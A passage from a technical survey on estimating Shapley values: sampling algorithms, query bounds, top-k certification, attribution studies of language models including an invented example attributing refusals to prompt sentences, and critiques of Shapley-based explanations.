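|---|---|---|---|---|
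| Proportional to 1/(k(n − k)) (KernelSHAP, group testing) | 1.69 | 3.74 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Equal for all sizes (Leverage SHAP) | 1.69 | 3.74 | 9.5 | 500 |
| Proportional to 1/√(k(n − k)) | 1.55 | 2.32 | 5.4 | 48 |

The mean squares in the first two rows grow like ln n. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) proves a matching lower bound for equally likely sizes, so a sharper analysis can't remove the logarithm there. In the last row, the mean square is at most π²/4 ≈ 2.47 for every n, but the largest update grows like √n, so KernelSHAP's distribution is safer for individual values when n is very large and ε is not small.

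For the vector error the best distribution wins outright. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved that it achieves a vector error of ε with order n/(ε²δ) queries. Li and colleagues improved 1/δ to ln(1/δ) by applying their vector inequality. For outputs of 0 and 1, with 1/2 subtracted, their Theorem 3.1 requires

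$$\frac{nD}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta$$

queries. That is about 182,000 for 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05. The same inequality prescribes 2.2 million queries for walks through a general f, more than twice the number of coalitions. They bound KernelSHAP's and Leverage SHAP's distributions by order n ln n · ln(1/δ)/ε².

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also constructed a payoff for which the best distribution does worse than Leverage SHAP's by a factor of √n. Li and colleagues point out that the payoffs in that example grow in proportion to n, so it does not apply to functions that output only 0 or 1.

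### Subtracting what is already known

Subtracting 1/2 from every output is a special case of subtracting a guess at the output. A guess closer to the actual output makes the updates smaller and leaves less to estimate.

The best constant is the average output p of the sampled coalitions. For a Boolean function, this changes the mean squared output from 1/4 to p(1 − p). If one in ten sampled coalitions wins, the mean squared output is 0.09, and the number of queries for a given accuracy falls by almost two thirds. Adalina, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, estimates this average from the same queries as the Shapley values and stores only a few running averages per feature. Reusing the queries introduces a small bias, and Li and colleagues prove that the expected squared error exceeds the error with the true average by at most an amount of order n/T², where T is the number of queries. Adapting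 in this way makes the constant in the guarantee nine times as large.

The tests of Adalina used boosted trees, whose exact values can be computed, trained on twelve datasets with 32 to 3,072 features. They allowed 1,000 queries per feature, or fewer on the three largest datasets. Adalina did consistently well on the Banzhaf value and its relatives, but on the Shapley value, unbiased KernelSHAP with the best distribution was sometimes much better. The comparison did not include permutation sampling, and the payoffs were scores rather than decisions.

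KernelSHAP's advantage probably comes from subtracting an amount that grows with coalition size. Larger coalitions tend to have higher outputs, and subtracting a constant can't correct for that. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting any function of the size leaves the expected estimates unchanged, and that the ideal function is the average output at each size. Methods that keep separate averages by size, such as stratified SVARM and Li and Yu's algorithm in *One Sample Fits All*, effectively make this correction, though they need memory of order n².

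In *Regression-Adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), Witter, Liu and Musco fit a simple model whose Shapley values can be computed exactly to the outputs, then use sampling only to correct for the difference between f and that model. Suppose a decision tree predicts f correctly on 95% of the sampled coalitions. The mean squared difference is then 0.05 instead of 0.25, so the correction takes about a fifth as many queries. The tree has to be fixed before the correction queries are made to keep the estimate unbiased.

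Another common refinement is to query each coalition together with its complement. Li and colleagues show that this pairing helps whenever the average product of the two outputs is positive, and that it can otherwise increase the error. With raw outputs of 0 and 1, the product is never negative, but part of the benefit comes from removing a constant. Subtracting 1/2 from the outputs also does this, and for the majority rule on 21 features it gives half the expected squared error of pairing. Once the constant is gone, pairing helps only if a coalition and its complement tend to have the same output.

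Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired KernelSHAP with reversed pairs of orderings on an exponential payoff with ten features. A pair of orderings gave smaller errors than a pair of coalitions but took ten times as many evaluations. After adjusting for the number of evaluations, KernelSHAP had the smaller errors.

### Walks or coalitions?

For the vector error, the expected results can be compared exactly. When every output is 1/2 or −1/2, coalition sampling with the best sizes has an expected squared error of

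$$\frac1T\left(\frac{nD}{4}-\|\varphi\|^2+\frac{c^2}{n}\right)$$

after T queries, where c is f(all on) − f(all off). Walks take n − 1 new queries each, so their expected squared error is $(n-1)(\mathbb{E}[A]-\|\varphi\|^2)/T$, where A is the number of output changes per walk. Walks are therefore at least as good whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[A]\le\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac D4.$$

The right-hand side tends to π²/4 as the number of features grows, so as a rule of thumb, walks are preferable when there are fewer than about 2.5 output changes per walk. The threshold approaches this limit slowly, reaching 1.63 for 20 features, 2.05 for 100 and 2.33 for 1,000. A monotone function has one change per walk, so walks are preferable whenever it has at least five features.

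For the five functions of 20 features from the discussion of vector error, these are the expected squared errors multiplied by the number of queries. The last column assumes that we know the average output at each coalition size and subtract it:

| Function | Walks | Coalitions, 1/2 subtracted | Coalitions, size averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature decides alone | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| 1 when more than half are on | 18 | 31 | 0 |
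| 1 when features "for" outnumber features "against" | 68 | 30 | 27 |
| Every output set once by a coin toss | about 190 | about 31 | about 31 |
| Parity | 380 | 31 | 0 |

Coalition sampling has nearly the same error for every function, while the error of walks ranges from zero to twelve times that. The last column also shows that the rule of thumb holds only for the version that subtracts 1/2. With a good correction, coalition sampling can be better than walks even for a monotone function.

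Coalition sampling has a larger advantage when the function is noisy, because random answers add output changes to a walk. Coalition sampling never subtracts one output from another, so noise doesn't make its updates larger. The bounds above therefore still hold, apart from the small extra task of averaging the outputs at the two end points. This makes coalition sampling well suited to conditional removal.

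A short trial run can show which method needs fewer queries for a given model. A hundred complete walks through 20 features take about 1,900 queries and give a good estimate of E[A]. If walks turn out to be the better method, the final estimate can include the contributions from these trial walks.

The final table lists the guarantees. The numbers in brackets are for 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, where enumeration takes 1,048,576 queries.

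| Method | Guarantee | Queries | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete walks | Each value within ε | Order n ln(n/δ)/ε² (101,614) | None |
| Walks with pivot search | Each value within ε | Order ln n · ln(n/δ)/ε² (6,687) | f is monotone |
| One ordering and its reverse | Exact values | 2n (40) | No interaction among three or more features |
| Stratification by position | Variance no higher than with independent draws | At least 2n² samples | Equal numbers per position |
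| Evenly spread orderings | No better order for general f | Gains shown by experiment | Payoff not too irregular |
| Coalitions, KernelSHAP sizes | Each value within ε | Order ln n · ln(n/δ)/ε² (10,121) | None |
| Complete walks | Vector error below ε | Order n² ln(1/δ)/ε² (2.2 million) | None |
| Group testing | Vector error below ε | Order n ln n · ln(n/δ)/ε² | None |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP sizes | Vector error below ε | Order n ln n · ln(1/δ)/ε² | Bounded outputs |
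| Coalitions, best sizes | Vector error below ε | Order n ln(1/δ)/ε² (182,000) | Bounded outputs |
| Adalina | Vector error below ε | Order n ln(1/δ)/ε², larger constant | Bounded outputs |

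## How are the estimates used to explain or summarise a model?

### One complete use

Suppose a tester wants to know which parts of a prompt make a language model refuse a request. The prompt, answers and estimates in this example are invented, but the query counts follow from the bounds above.

The features are the 20 sentences of a prompt that asks for help opening a locked flat. To query a coalition, the tester sends the model a fixed opening line followed by only the sentences in the coalition, and records 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The opening line gives the model something to answer when all 20 sentences are removed. The model answers the opening line alone and refuses the full prompt, so the Shapley values sum to 1.

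The tester wants all 20 values within ε = 0.05 with probability at least 95%. Binary search for the pivot won't work because refusal isn't monotone: adding a sentence such as "I am a licensed locksmith" may turn a refusal into an answer. Complete walks would take 101,614 queries, and coalition sampling takes 10,121. If each query uses 250 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), coalition sampling uses about 2.5 million tokens. At one second per query, it takes 2.8 hours, or under ten minutes with 20 queries in parallel.

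Because language models sample their words, the same coalition can get different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it keeps the sum of the values correct. It also warns that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is. If the model refuses the full prompt 70% of the time and the tester stores a refusal, the stored output is 1 instead of 0.7. This output has a weight of 1/20 in every value, so all 20 values rise by 0.015. Sending the full prompt and the bare line 50 times each and averaging the results takes 98 extra queries and nearly removes this error.

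Suppose the run gives these estimates:

| Sentence | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| "The flat is not mine." | 0.46 | 0.41 to 0.51 |
| "Nobody must notice." | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| "I have to be inside by midnight." | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| "I am a licensed locksmith." | −0.14 | −0.19 to −0.09 |
| Each of the other 16 | −0.03 to 0.04 | contains 0 |

The tester can then report: "For this prompt and model version, with sentences removed by deletion, 'The flat is not mine' has a Shapley value for refusal between 0.41 and 0.51, the highest of the 20 sentences. 'I am a licensed locksmith' has a negative value. All 20 intervals contain the true values in at least 95% of runs." The tester cannot conclude from these results that the other 16 sentences have no effect.

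### Putting features in order

Bachrach and colleagues rank players by their confidence intervals. If no two intervals overlap and each contains its true value, sorting the players by estimate gives the correct ranking. By their Lemma 2, if each of m intervals misses its true value with probability at most δ/m, the ranking is wrong with probability at most δ. When some intervals overlap, the pairs that don't overlap still give a partial order. In the example, the first two sentences are in the right order if the intervals contain the true values. The third has a higher estimate than the 16 small ones, but its interval overlaps with some of theirs.

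Intervals of ±ε separate two features only if their estimates differ by more than 2ε, so a full ranking takes many queries. For a non-constant monotone function, the estimates from walks are non-negative and sum to 1. Five estimates more than 0.1 apart would sum to more than 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1, so with ε = 0.05 at most four features can have intervals that don't overlap each other. Ranking 20 features this way requires ε below 1/380, which takes about 483,000 orderings and up to 2.4 million queries with pivot search. Enumeration takes 1,048,576 queries and gives the exact values.

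Comparing just two sentences is much less demanding if the tester chooses them before the run, because only the error of their difference matters. In coalition sampling, the variance of the difference is at most Λ/2 per query, or about 3.5 for 20 features. After 10,121 queries, a difference of 0.037 is enough to order the two sentences with 95% confidence, using the normal approximation. That confidence level doesn't hold for a pair chosen because its estimates looked far apart.

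### Values too small to detect

With an additive error of up to ε, the estimate may be 0 for a Shapley value whose absolute value is at most ε. If the interval of ±ε around the estimate contains the true value, it is certain to exclude 0 only when the true value is more than 2ε in absolute value. For smaller values, whether the interval excludes 0 depends on where the estimate falls.

The AND of n features is 1 only when all of them are on. In every ordering, the last feature is the pivot, the one that changes the output from 0 to 1, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/n. With 20 features, that value is 0.05. If the margin of error is also 0.05, the interval around even a perfect estimate runs from 0 to 0.1. This interval includes 0, even though turning off any one feature when all are on changes the output.

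Other evidence can show whether such a feature matters. If f is monotone, a feature that is the pivot even once must have a positive value, whatever its interval. The tester can also remove each feature in turn from the full input, which takes 20 queries and identifies every feature of an AND. This test fails for an OR, because any one of the remaining features is enough to keep the output unchanged. It also doesn't divide the output among the features. Naudot and colleagues point out that it gives each feature of a two-feature AND a score of 1, for a total of 2.

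### Certifying the top features

Many users only want the few most important features. *SHAP@k* is motivated by the American rule that lenders must give rejected applicants reasons, which in practice means a short list of features. Its method returns k features and is designed to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none has a Shapley value more than ε below the true kth-highest value.

The method separates the k features with the highest estimates from the rest. At each step, it samples only two features, the one with the lowest lower limit in the top group and the one with the highest upper limit among the rest. It stops when that upper limit exceeds that lower limit by at most ε. A feature far ahead of the others needs few samples, even if its exact value is still uncertain.

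The tests used neural networks trained on four credit datasets, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.000001. This table shows the average number of model evaluations, with the number of coalitions added for comparison:

| Dataset | Features | All coalitions | Sampling, all values | Sampling, top 4 | KernelSHAP, all values | KernelSHAP, top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 397,607 | 27,982 | 221,114 | 27,632 |
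| HELOC | 23 | 8,388,608 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 59,230 | 12,986 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 32,768 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 34,336 | 7,275 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 2,048 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 6,883 | 5,593 |

The savings range from a factor of 1.2 to 14.2. For the smallest dataset, enumeration outperforms all four methods because the tests used a single accepted applicant as the baseline. The guarantee relies on normal confidence intervals whose failure probabilities are adjusted for the number of features but not for the repeated checks. The method does not rank the k features, though running it for 1, 2 and so on up to k would.

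Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, also certify the order. They test whether the top-ranked feature's margin over each other feature is too large to be chance, given that it came first. If it is, they test second place in the same way, and continue down the ranking until a test fails. In the usual case, where the runner-up is the hardest to rule out, the leader's margin over it must exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference for 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Requiring instead that the two features' confidence intervals not overlap, with each interval widened to allow for 20 features, takes a margin about 2.2 times as large if the variances are equal, and so nearly five times as many samples.

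In experiments on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases per dataset and 50 runs per case, the test's error rate never exceeded the permitted level. On German Credit, the test could not confirm even the top feature at the 95% level for more than a quarter of the cases.

When the adaptive method StableSHAP leaves a pair of features unresolved, it discards both features' samples and draws new ones, which avoids the bias of checking the same data repeatedly. It sets the new sample size from the estimated gap between their values. For a monotone function and values of 0.20 and 0.18, it needs about 3,000 samples per feature, or 12,000 queries for the pair. Halving the gap roughly quadruples these numbers, and no sample size can separate features with equal values.

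The test assumes independent estimates. If the estimates come from the same walks, they are not independent, so the variance of a margin has to be computed from the differences within each walk.

*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) chooses samples that make features easier to compare. The method draws a size from 0 to n with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. It measures each feature's contribution to the coalition by adding the feature if it is absent or removing it if it is present. This takes n + 1 queries and gives one unbiased estimate of each feature's Shapley value. Because all the estimates use the same coalition, their errors tend to rise and fall together and partly cancel when features are compared.

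For the AND of 20 features, the difference between two features' contributions has a variance of 0.1 per walk and 0.0048 per shared coalition, which is 21 times smaller. Kolpaczki and colleagues found in their experiments that the best method for estimating all the values is not always the best for finding the top k.

### Summaries over many cases

A company may want to know how much each of 20 instructions in a chatbot's system prompt (the standing text before every conversation) contributes to refusals across all user requests. Each request is a case with its own Boolean function, and averaging an instruction's signed Shapley values across requests shows whether it increases or decreases refusals overall.

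This average does not require an accurate estimate for any single request. As with background cases, the variance for a given number of walks is lowest when every walk uses a new request.

Each contribution is still −1, 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as before. With one walk for each of 5,348 random requests, all 20 averages are within 0.05 of their true values with 95% probability. At 21 queries per walk, this takes 112,308 queries, hardly more than estimating the values for a single request. Using more walks per request makes sense only when few requests are available.

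SAGE divides a model's predictive performance among its features. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that explaining each case separately and averaging the results took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as sampling the average directly. They also used SAGE to find faulty data. When they shifted the month by one in a bank's test data, the month's SAGE value fell sharply. But a high SAGE value is not in itself a reason to keep a feature when building a new model. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that Shapley's axioms do not guarantee a good selection of features.

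Sampling errors no longer cancel when absolute values are averaged. The average of |φ̂| is at least |φ|, and is larger whenever the estimate can fall on either side of 0. Suppose that in every case, a feature turns the output on in 5% of orderings and off in another 5%. Its value is always 0, but with 25 walks per case its average absolute estimate is about 0.048. A second feature that turns the output on in 4% of orderings and never turns it off correctly gets 0.04, but ranks below the first. Averaging over more cases doesn't fix this, but using 2,500 walks per case lowers the first feature's score to 0.005.

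The bias disappears if a feature pushes the output in only one direction within each case, as in a monotone function. Otherwise, the average square is easier to estimate than the average absolute value. For each case, the product of the feature's contributions from two independent walks has expected value φ², so averaging these products over cases gives an unbiased estimate of the average square. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) also uses independent samples to estimate products of expectations.

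For averages of absolute values, both the number of cases, N, and the number of walks per case, m, have to grow. Rainforth and colleagues' general bound on the mean squared error is of order 1/N + 1/m, which favours increasing N and m in proportion. With 10,000 walks in total, that might mean 100 cases with 100 walks each. If the true values do not cluster at 0, the error is of order 1/N + 1/m², which favours more cases with fewer walks each, such as 460 cases with 22 walks. These examples ignore constants, which have to be estimated from a trial run. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) shows that, for a related measure of variance, the best split depends on the quantity being estimated.

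### Studies of language models

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) masks random sets of words, sentences or image patches and records how the model's output changes. It fits boosted decision trees to the results, then extracts the important features and interactions from the trees. Shapley values can then be calculated from these with a formula.

The method was tested on film reviews, two question-answering tasks and image captions, using between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries for an input with n features. That is 768 to 3,072 queries for a text of 64 sentences, and 9,216 to 36,864 for one of 512 words. The outputs were continuous scores, and the method has no guarantee of the form "within ε".

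Butler and colleagues tested explanations on 1,000 new masks per input and measured faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts. *ProxySPEX* scored about 15% to 25% higher than a linear model without interactions, and needed about a tenth as many queries as its predecessor, SPEX, to reach the same faithfulness. Removing the features *ProxySPEX* selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the linear model selected.

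In earlier tests, SHAP values reportedly had an R² below 0, worse than always predicting the average. This need not mean that the SHAP estimates were inaccurate, because R² gives every coalition equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight. For the lender's rule, adding up the exact Shapley values of the features that are on gives an R² of 0.64, while the best additive prediction reaches 0.73. For the AND of 20 features, the exact values add up to about 0.5 for a typical coalition, but the output is 0 for every coalition except one, so R² is far below 0.

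Sampling error can also distort tests that start by ranking the features. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) scored rankings by how quickly a model's prediction changed as features were inserted in order, and averaged the scores over 2,000 molecules. The average was 0.052 with a small sample of Shapley contributions and 0.149 with half a million. Noise in the ranking tends to lower the score, so the score was biased even though the Shapley estimates were unbiased.

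Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of four to ten symptoms, which served as the features, and asked for the most likely disease. They then measured how similar each answer was to the answer for the full list. Computing exact values with stored answers took 16 to 1,024 queries. They judged each method's faithfulness by the angle between its list of values and the Shapley values computed from fresh answers. Values computed from stored answers agreed most consistently, and removing one symptom at a time gave the most erratic results.

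A third method, which computes Shapley values within a sliding window of three symptoms and leaves the others on, fell in between. Its results depend on the order in which the features are listed. For the lender's rule, a window of two gives income 1, the home 1/4 and the guarantor 1/2, although the home and the guarantor play identical roles. The agreement measure also does not depend on scale, so doubling every value would not change it.

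For long contexts, such as a set of retrieved documents, *TracLLM* (2025) uses a payoff of 1 if the model gives the same output as before and 0 otherwise. It proves that every group of texts containing a responsible text has a positive Shapley value if any one responsible text is enough to produce the output, or if all of them are necessary. In either case, if three groups contain responsible texts, each has a value of 1/3. Ten walks miss a particular one of these groups with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so a short run can find all three even though its estimates are rough.

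Small effects take many more queries to detect. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute changes in language models' accuracy to 100 adjectives in the prompt. With a new test question for each query, coalition sampling would need about 18,000 queries to estimate all 100 values to within 0.05, and about 435,000 to estimate them to within 0.01. If the adjectives together raised accuracy by ten percentage points, their average value would be 0.001, a tenth of the smaller margin of error.

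## What do the values reveal about the model, and what do they hide?

From here on, we assume that the n Shapley values are exact. Even exact values summarize a function with $2^n$ outputs, so they leave out most of its detail. How much this matters depends on the kind of function and on what a reader wants to learn from the values.

### Sharing out the products

Any function of yes/no inputs is a sum of products of features,

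$$f(x)=\sum_T a_T\prod_{i\in T}x_i,\qquad a_T=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}f(S),$$

where T runs over all sets of features. It is easiest to find the coefficients from the smallest sets upwards. The empty set has coefficient f(all off), and every other coefficient is f(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller sets inside T. In the lender's rule, no single feature wins approval, so single features have coefficient 0. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} win, so they have coefficient 1. All three features together also win, but the two pairs inside them already add up to 2, so the triple has coefficient −1. The result is $x_1x_2+x_1x_3-x_1x_2x_3$.

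A product of k features gives each of them a value of 1/k, because each is equally likely to arrive last. By additivity,

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{a_T}{|T|}.$$

For the lender's rule, this gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as before.

The coefficient of a product of two or more features is an interaction, the part of the output that smaller sets of features don't explain. The −1 in the lender's rule is there because a home and a guarantor are substitutes for an applicant with an income. The equal split keeps the size of each interaction but doesn't show which features took part in it. For example, both features have a value of 1/2 under "$x_1$ and $x_2$", which is $x_1x_2$, and under "$x_1$ or $x_2$", which is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. Yet an applicant who has both features and loses one would lose the loan under the first rule and keep it under the second.

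This is an instance of a general ambiguity, because every f has the same Shapley values as its mirror image, the function that is 1 on a coalition exactly when f is 0 on the features outside it. Adding feature i to a coalition in the mirror image has the same effect as adding it, in f, to the other features outside that coalition. Each feature therefore has the same effect in an ordering under the mirror image as in the reversed ordering under f, and its average over all orderings is the same for both functions. AND and OR are mirror images, and so are the lender's rule and "an income, or else both a home and a guarantor".

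With two features, the 16 possible Boolean functions produce only nine different lists of Shapley values. With 20 features, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions but fewer than $2^{1{,}242}$ possible lists, because each value is a multiple of 1/20! between −1 and 1.

### Parity looks like a constant

Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of features are on, is the worst case of this loss. Its values are all 0 for even n, and the expansion shows how the products cancel. Every product of k features has coefficient $(-2)^{k-1}$. With four features, each feature appears once alone, in three pairs, in three triples and in the product of all four, so its value is

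$$1-3\cdot\frac22+3\cdot\frac43-\frac84=0.$$

Flipping any feature always changes the output of parity and never changes the output of a constant function, but when the number of features n is even, all the Shapley values of both functions are zero. When n is odd, parity has the same Shapley values as a majority vote.

The choice of replacement values affects how this failure looks. Suppose each removed feature is replaced with 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the case has all 20 features on. The average output stays at 1/2 until the last feature is known, then falls to 0. Each feature therefore gets −1/40. The values are no longer all zero, but they still don't show that changing any one feature always changes the output.

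Complete walks show how often each feature turned the output on and how often it turned the output off. The Shapley value is only the difference between these two rates. With 20 features, both rates are 1/2 for parity and 0 for a constant, so every Shapley value is 0 in both cases. Reporting both rates takes no extra queries.

If f is monotone, there is nothing to cancel, and an exact zero means that f ignores the feature.

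### Recovering a voting rule

For some monotone functions, the values largely determine the whole function. Weighted voting rules are an example, where feature i has a weight $w_i\ge 0$ and the quota is q. The lender's rule is one, with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3. De and colleagues study the inverse Shapley problem, which is to find a weighted voting rule whose Shapley values match a given list, at least approximately. Someone designing a council might decide how much power each member should have, then look for weights that produce it. Earlier methods were heuristics or took exponential time.

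Their solution builds on an idea from C. K. Chow, who in 1961 studied which numbers are enough to identify a weighted voting rule. For an input x drawn uniformly at random from all $2^n$ inputs, the Chow parameters of f are its average output, $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$, and the n averages $\mathbb{E}[f(x)x_i]$. No two weighted voting rules have the same Chow parameters.

To see why, let f be a weighted voting rule and let g be any Boolean function with the same parameters. Adjust the quota slightly, if necessary, so that no input hits it exactly. Multiplying out the average

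$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)\Big(\sum_i w_ix_i-q\Big)\Big]$$

leaves only differences between the parameters of f and those of g, so the average is 0. But if f(x) = 1 and g(x) = 0, both factors are positive, and if f(x) = 0 and g(x) = 1, both are negative. Every disagreement would make the average larger than 0, so there can't be any.

The Chow parameters determine the Banzhaf values through $\beta_i=4\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)x_i]-2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$. For the Shapley values, De and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the coalition-sampling distribution, which favours small and large coalitions. Chow's argument still works because this distribution can produce every coalition except the empty and the full one. The coalition-sampling formula then relates the Shapley values to the new averages $\mathbb{E}[f(S)x_i]$, and for a non-constant voting rule it is $\varphi_i=\frac1n+\Lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[f(S)x_i]-\mathbb{E}[f(S)|S|/n]\big)$.

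However, the formula subtracts the same amount, $\mathbb{E}[f(S)|S|/n]$, from every feature's average, and this amount can't be computed from the Shapley values. Neither can the average output, $\mathbb{E}[f(S)]$. A non-constant weighted voting rule is therefore determined by its Shapley values together with these two numbers, but not by the values alone.

The lender's rule and its mirror image have the same Shapley values but different outputs. Both have weights 2, 1 and 1, but the mirror image has a quota of 2. Of the six coalitions with one or two features, two win under the lender's rule and four under its mirror image. The rules "at least 5 of 20" and "at least 15 of 20" also differ only in their quotas. Every feature has a value of 0.05 under both, but the rules disagree on 97% of all coalitions.

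An auditor who knows that a model is a scorecard can estimate both missing averages without extra model evaluations. Coalition sampling with KernelSHAP's distribution of sizes already draws the right coalitions, so the auditor can reuse their outputs.

### The algorithm and its limits

The algorithm of De and colleagues receives only the list of values, so it tries many guesses for the two missing averages, spaced closely enough that one pair is nearly right. For each pair it does the following:

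1. Convert the Shapley values into the averages $\mathbb{E}[f(S)x_i]$.
2. Build a function with nearly the same averages, using a procedure by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan. Start from a weighted sum with all weights at zero. While some average is too far off, add or subtract a small multiple of the corresponding feature, and cut the result off at the lowest and highest permitted outputs. The number of rounds is at most 64 divided by the square of the permitted error.
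3. Replace this function, which can take values between the two outputs, by the weighted voting rule with the same weights and quota.
4. Estimate the new rule's Shapley values by sampling, and accept the rule if they are close enough to the target.

The third step needs justification because rounding could change the averages again. De and colleagues rule this out with an approximate version of Chow's argument (their Lemma 15). If the averages of f and g nearly match, the two functions can differ substantially only on coalitions whose total weight is close to the quota. They prove that such coalitions are rare when the quota lies between a fraction η/2 and a fraction 1 − η/2 of the total weight, where η is a small constant such as 1/1,000. With a more extreme quota, the rule is usually close to a constant function anyway.

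If the desired values are much closer than ε to those of some rule of this kind, the algorithm finds a weighted voting rule whose values are within a vector error of ε (Theorem 26, the main theorem). For any fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in n, with an exponent that does not depend on ε, but it is exponential in a power of 1/ε. Sampled estimates would also need to be far more accurate than ε to meet the theorem's condition.

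For rules with whole-number weights of at most W, a second theorem (Theorem 27) gives a running time polynomial in n and W, with a vector error of $n^{-1/8}$ for outputs of −1 and +1. On the 0/1 scale, this error is 0.34 for 20 features and falls to 0.05 only at 100 million features. The proof allows any exponent below 1/6, but reaching 0.05 would still take more than a million features. De and colleagues left open whether the running time can be made polynomial in 1/ε, and conjectured that finding a rule with exactly the desired values is #P-hard.

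Both theorems guarantee a rule with similar Shapley values, but not necessarily a similar rule. For example, the algorithm may return "at least 5 of 20" when the values came from "at least 15 of 20". Similar values are enough for designing a council with a given distribution of power, but not for predicting whether a particular coalition wins. The theorems give no guarantee for models that are not weighted votes.

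### A feature that no guarantee needs

The most direct attack on Shapley values as explanations concerns single decisions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a logical definition of explanation. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the model's output, whatever the other features' values. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to get a different output.

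The lender refuses an applicant who has a guarantor but neither an income nor a home. The missing income is enough for a refusal, so income is relevant and the other two features are irrelevant. If removed features are drawn uniformly at random, as Huang and Marques-Silva do, the payoff of a coalition is an average output, and the Shapley values are −5/12 for income, −1/24 for the home and 1/12 for the guarantor. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the lender's rule, written in another form, as an example in which irrelevant features have non-zero values.

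In this case, the relevant feature at least comes first, but it doesn't come first in an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023). The function has four features and is 1 when $x_1=0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1. We can think of it as an alarm that sounds when maintenance mode ($x_1$) is off and exactly one of three sensors fires. Suppose that all four features are 0, so maintenance mode is off, no sensor fires, and the alarm is silent.

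The three silent sensors guarantee this outcome, and no smaller set does. The sensors are therefore relevant and the switch is irrelevant. This table shows what the switch contributes when it joins k of the sensors:

| Sensors already known to be silent | Chance of alarm, switch unknown | Chance of alarm, switch known to be off maintenance | Contribution of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
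| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is equally likely in a random ordering, so the switch has a value of 11/64, or about 0.17. The four values must sum to the final output minus the average output, which is 0 − 3/16. The three sensors share the remainder equally by symmetry, so each has a value of −23/192, or about −0.12. The switch therefore has the largest value in absolute terms, although it is the irrelevant feature.

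The gap widens with more features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that such functions exist for every n ≥ 4, using the same construction with more sensors. With 19 sensors and one switch, the irrelevant switch has a value of 0.05 and each relevant sensor about −0.0026, a 19-fold difference in magnitude. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives further proofs of this kind.

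### How often does it happen?

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every Boolean function of four features except the two constant ones, 65,534 functions in all. With 16 inputs each, that makes 1,048,544 cases. They found an irrelevant feature with the largest absolute value in 1,664 of them, or 0.16%. These cases are spread over 1,248 functions. The next table counts the functions that show each problem for at least one of their 16 inputs:

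| Problem | Functions | Share of 65,534 |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| The same, and both values have the same sign | 7,632 | 11.65% |
| A relevant feature has a value of 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1,248 | 1.90% |

This table counts a function if a problem occurs on even one of its 16 inputs, which makes the problems look more frequent than they are for a single decision. The count also weights every truth table equally, although most truth tables are nothing like those of trained models.

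Irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes/no features. Depending on the dataset, this happened for between 3% and 59% of the inputs. In one case from the dataset xd6, two of the three highest-ranked features were irrelevant, while six relevant features had the lowest values. These are small problems with only yes/no inputs, so we can infer little from the results about how often a credit model with continuous inputs would behave this way.

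The work had a mixed reception. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* notes that the NeurIPS conference rejected it in 2023, and it recommends reading the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### Two different questions

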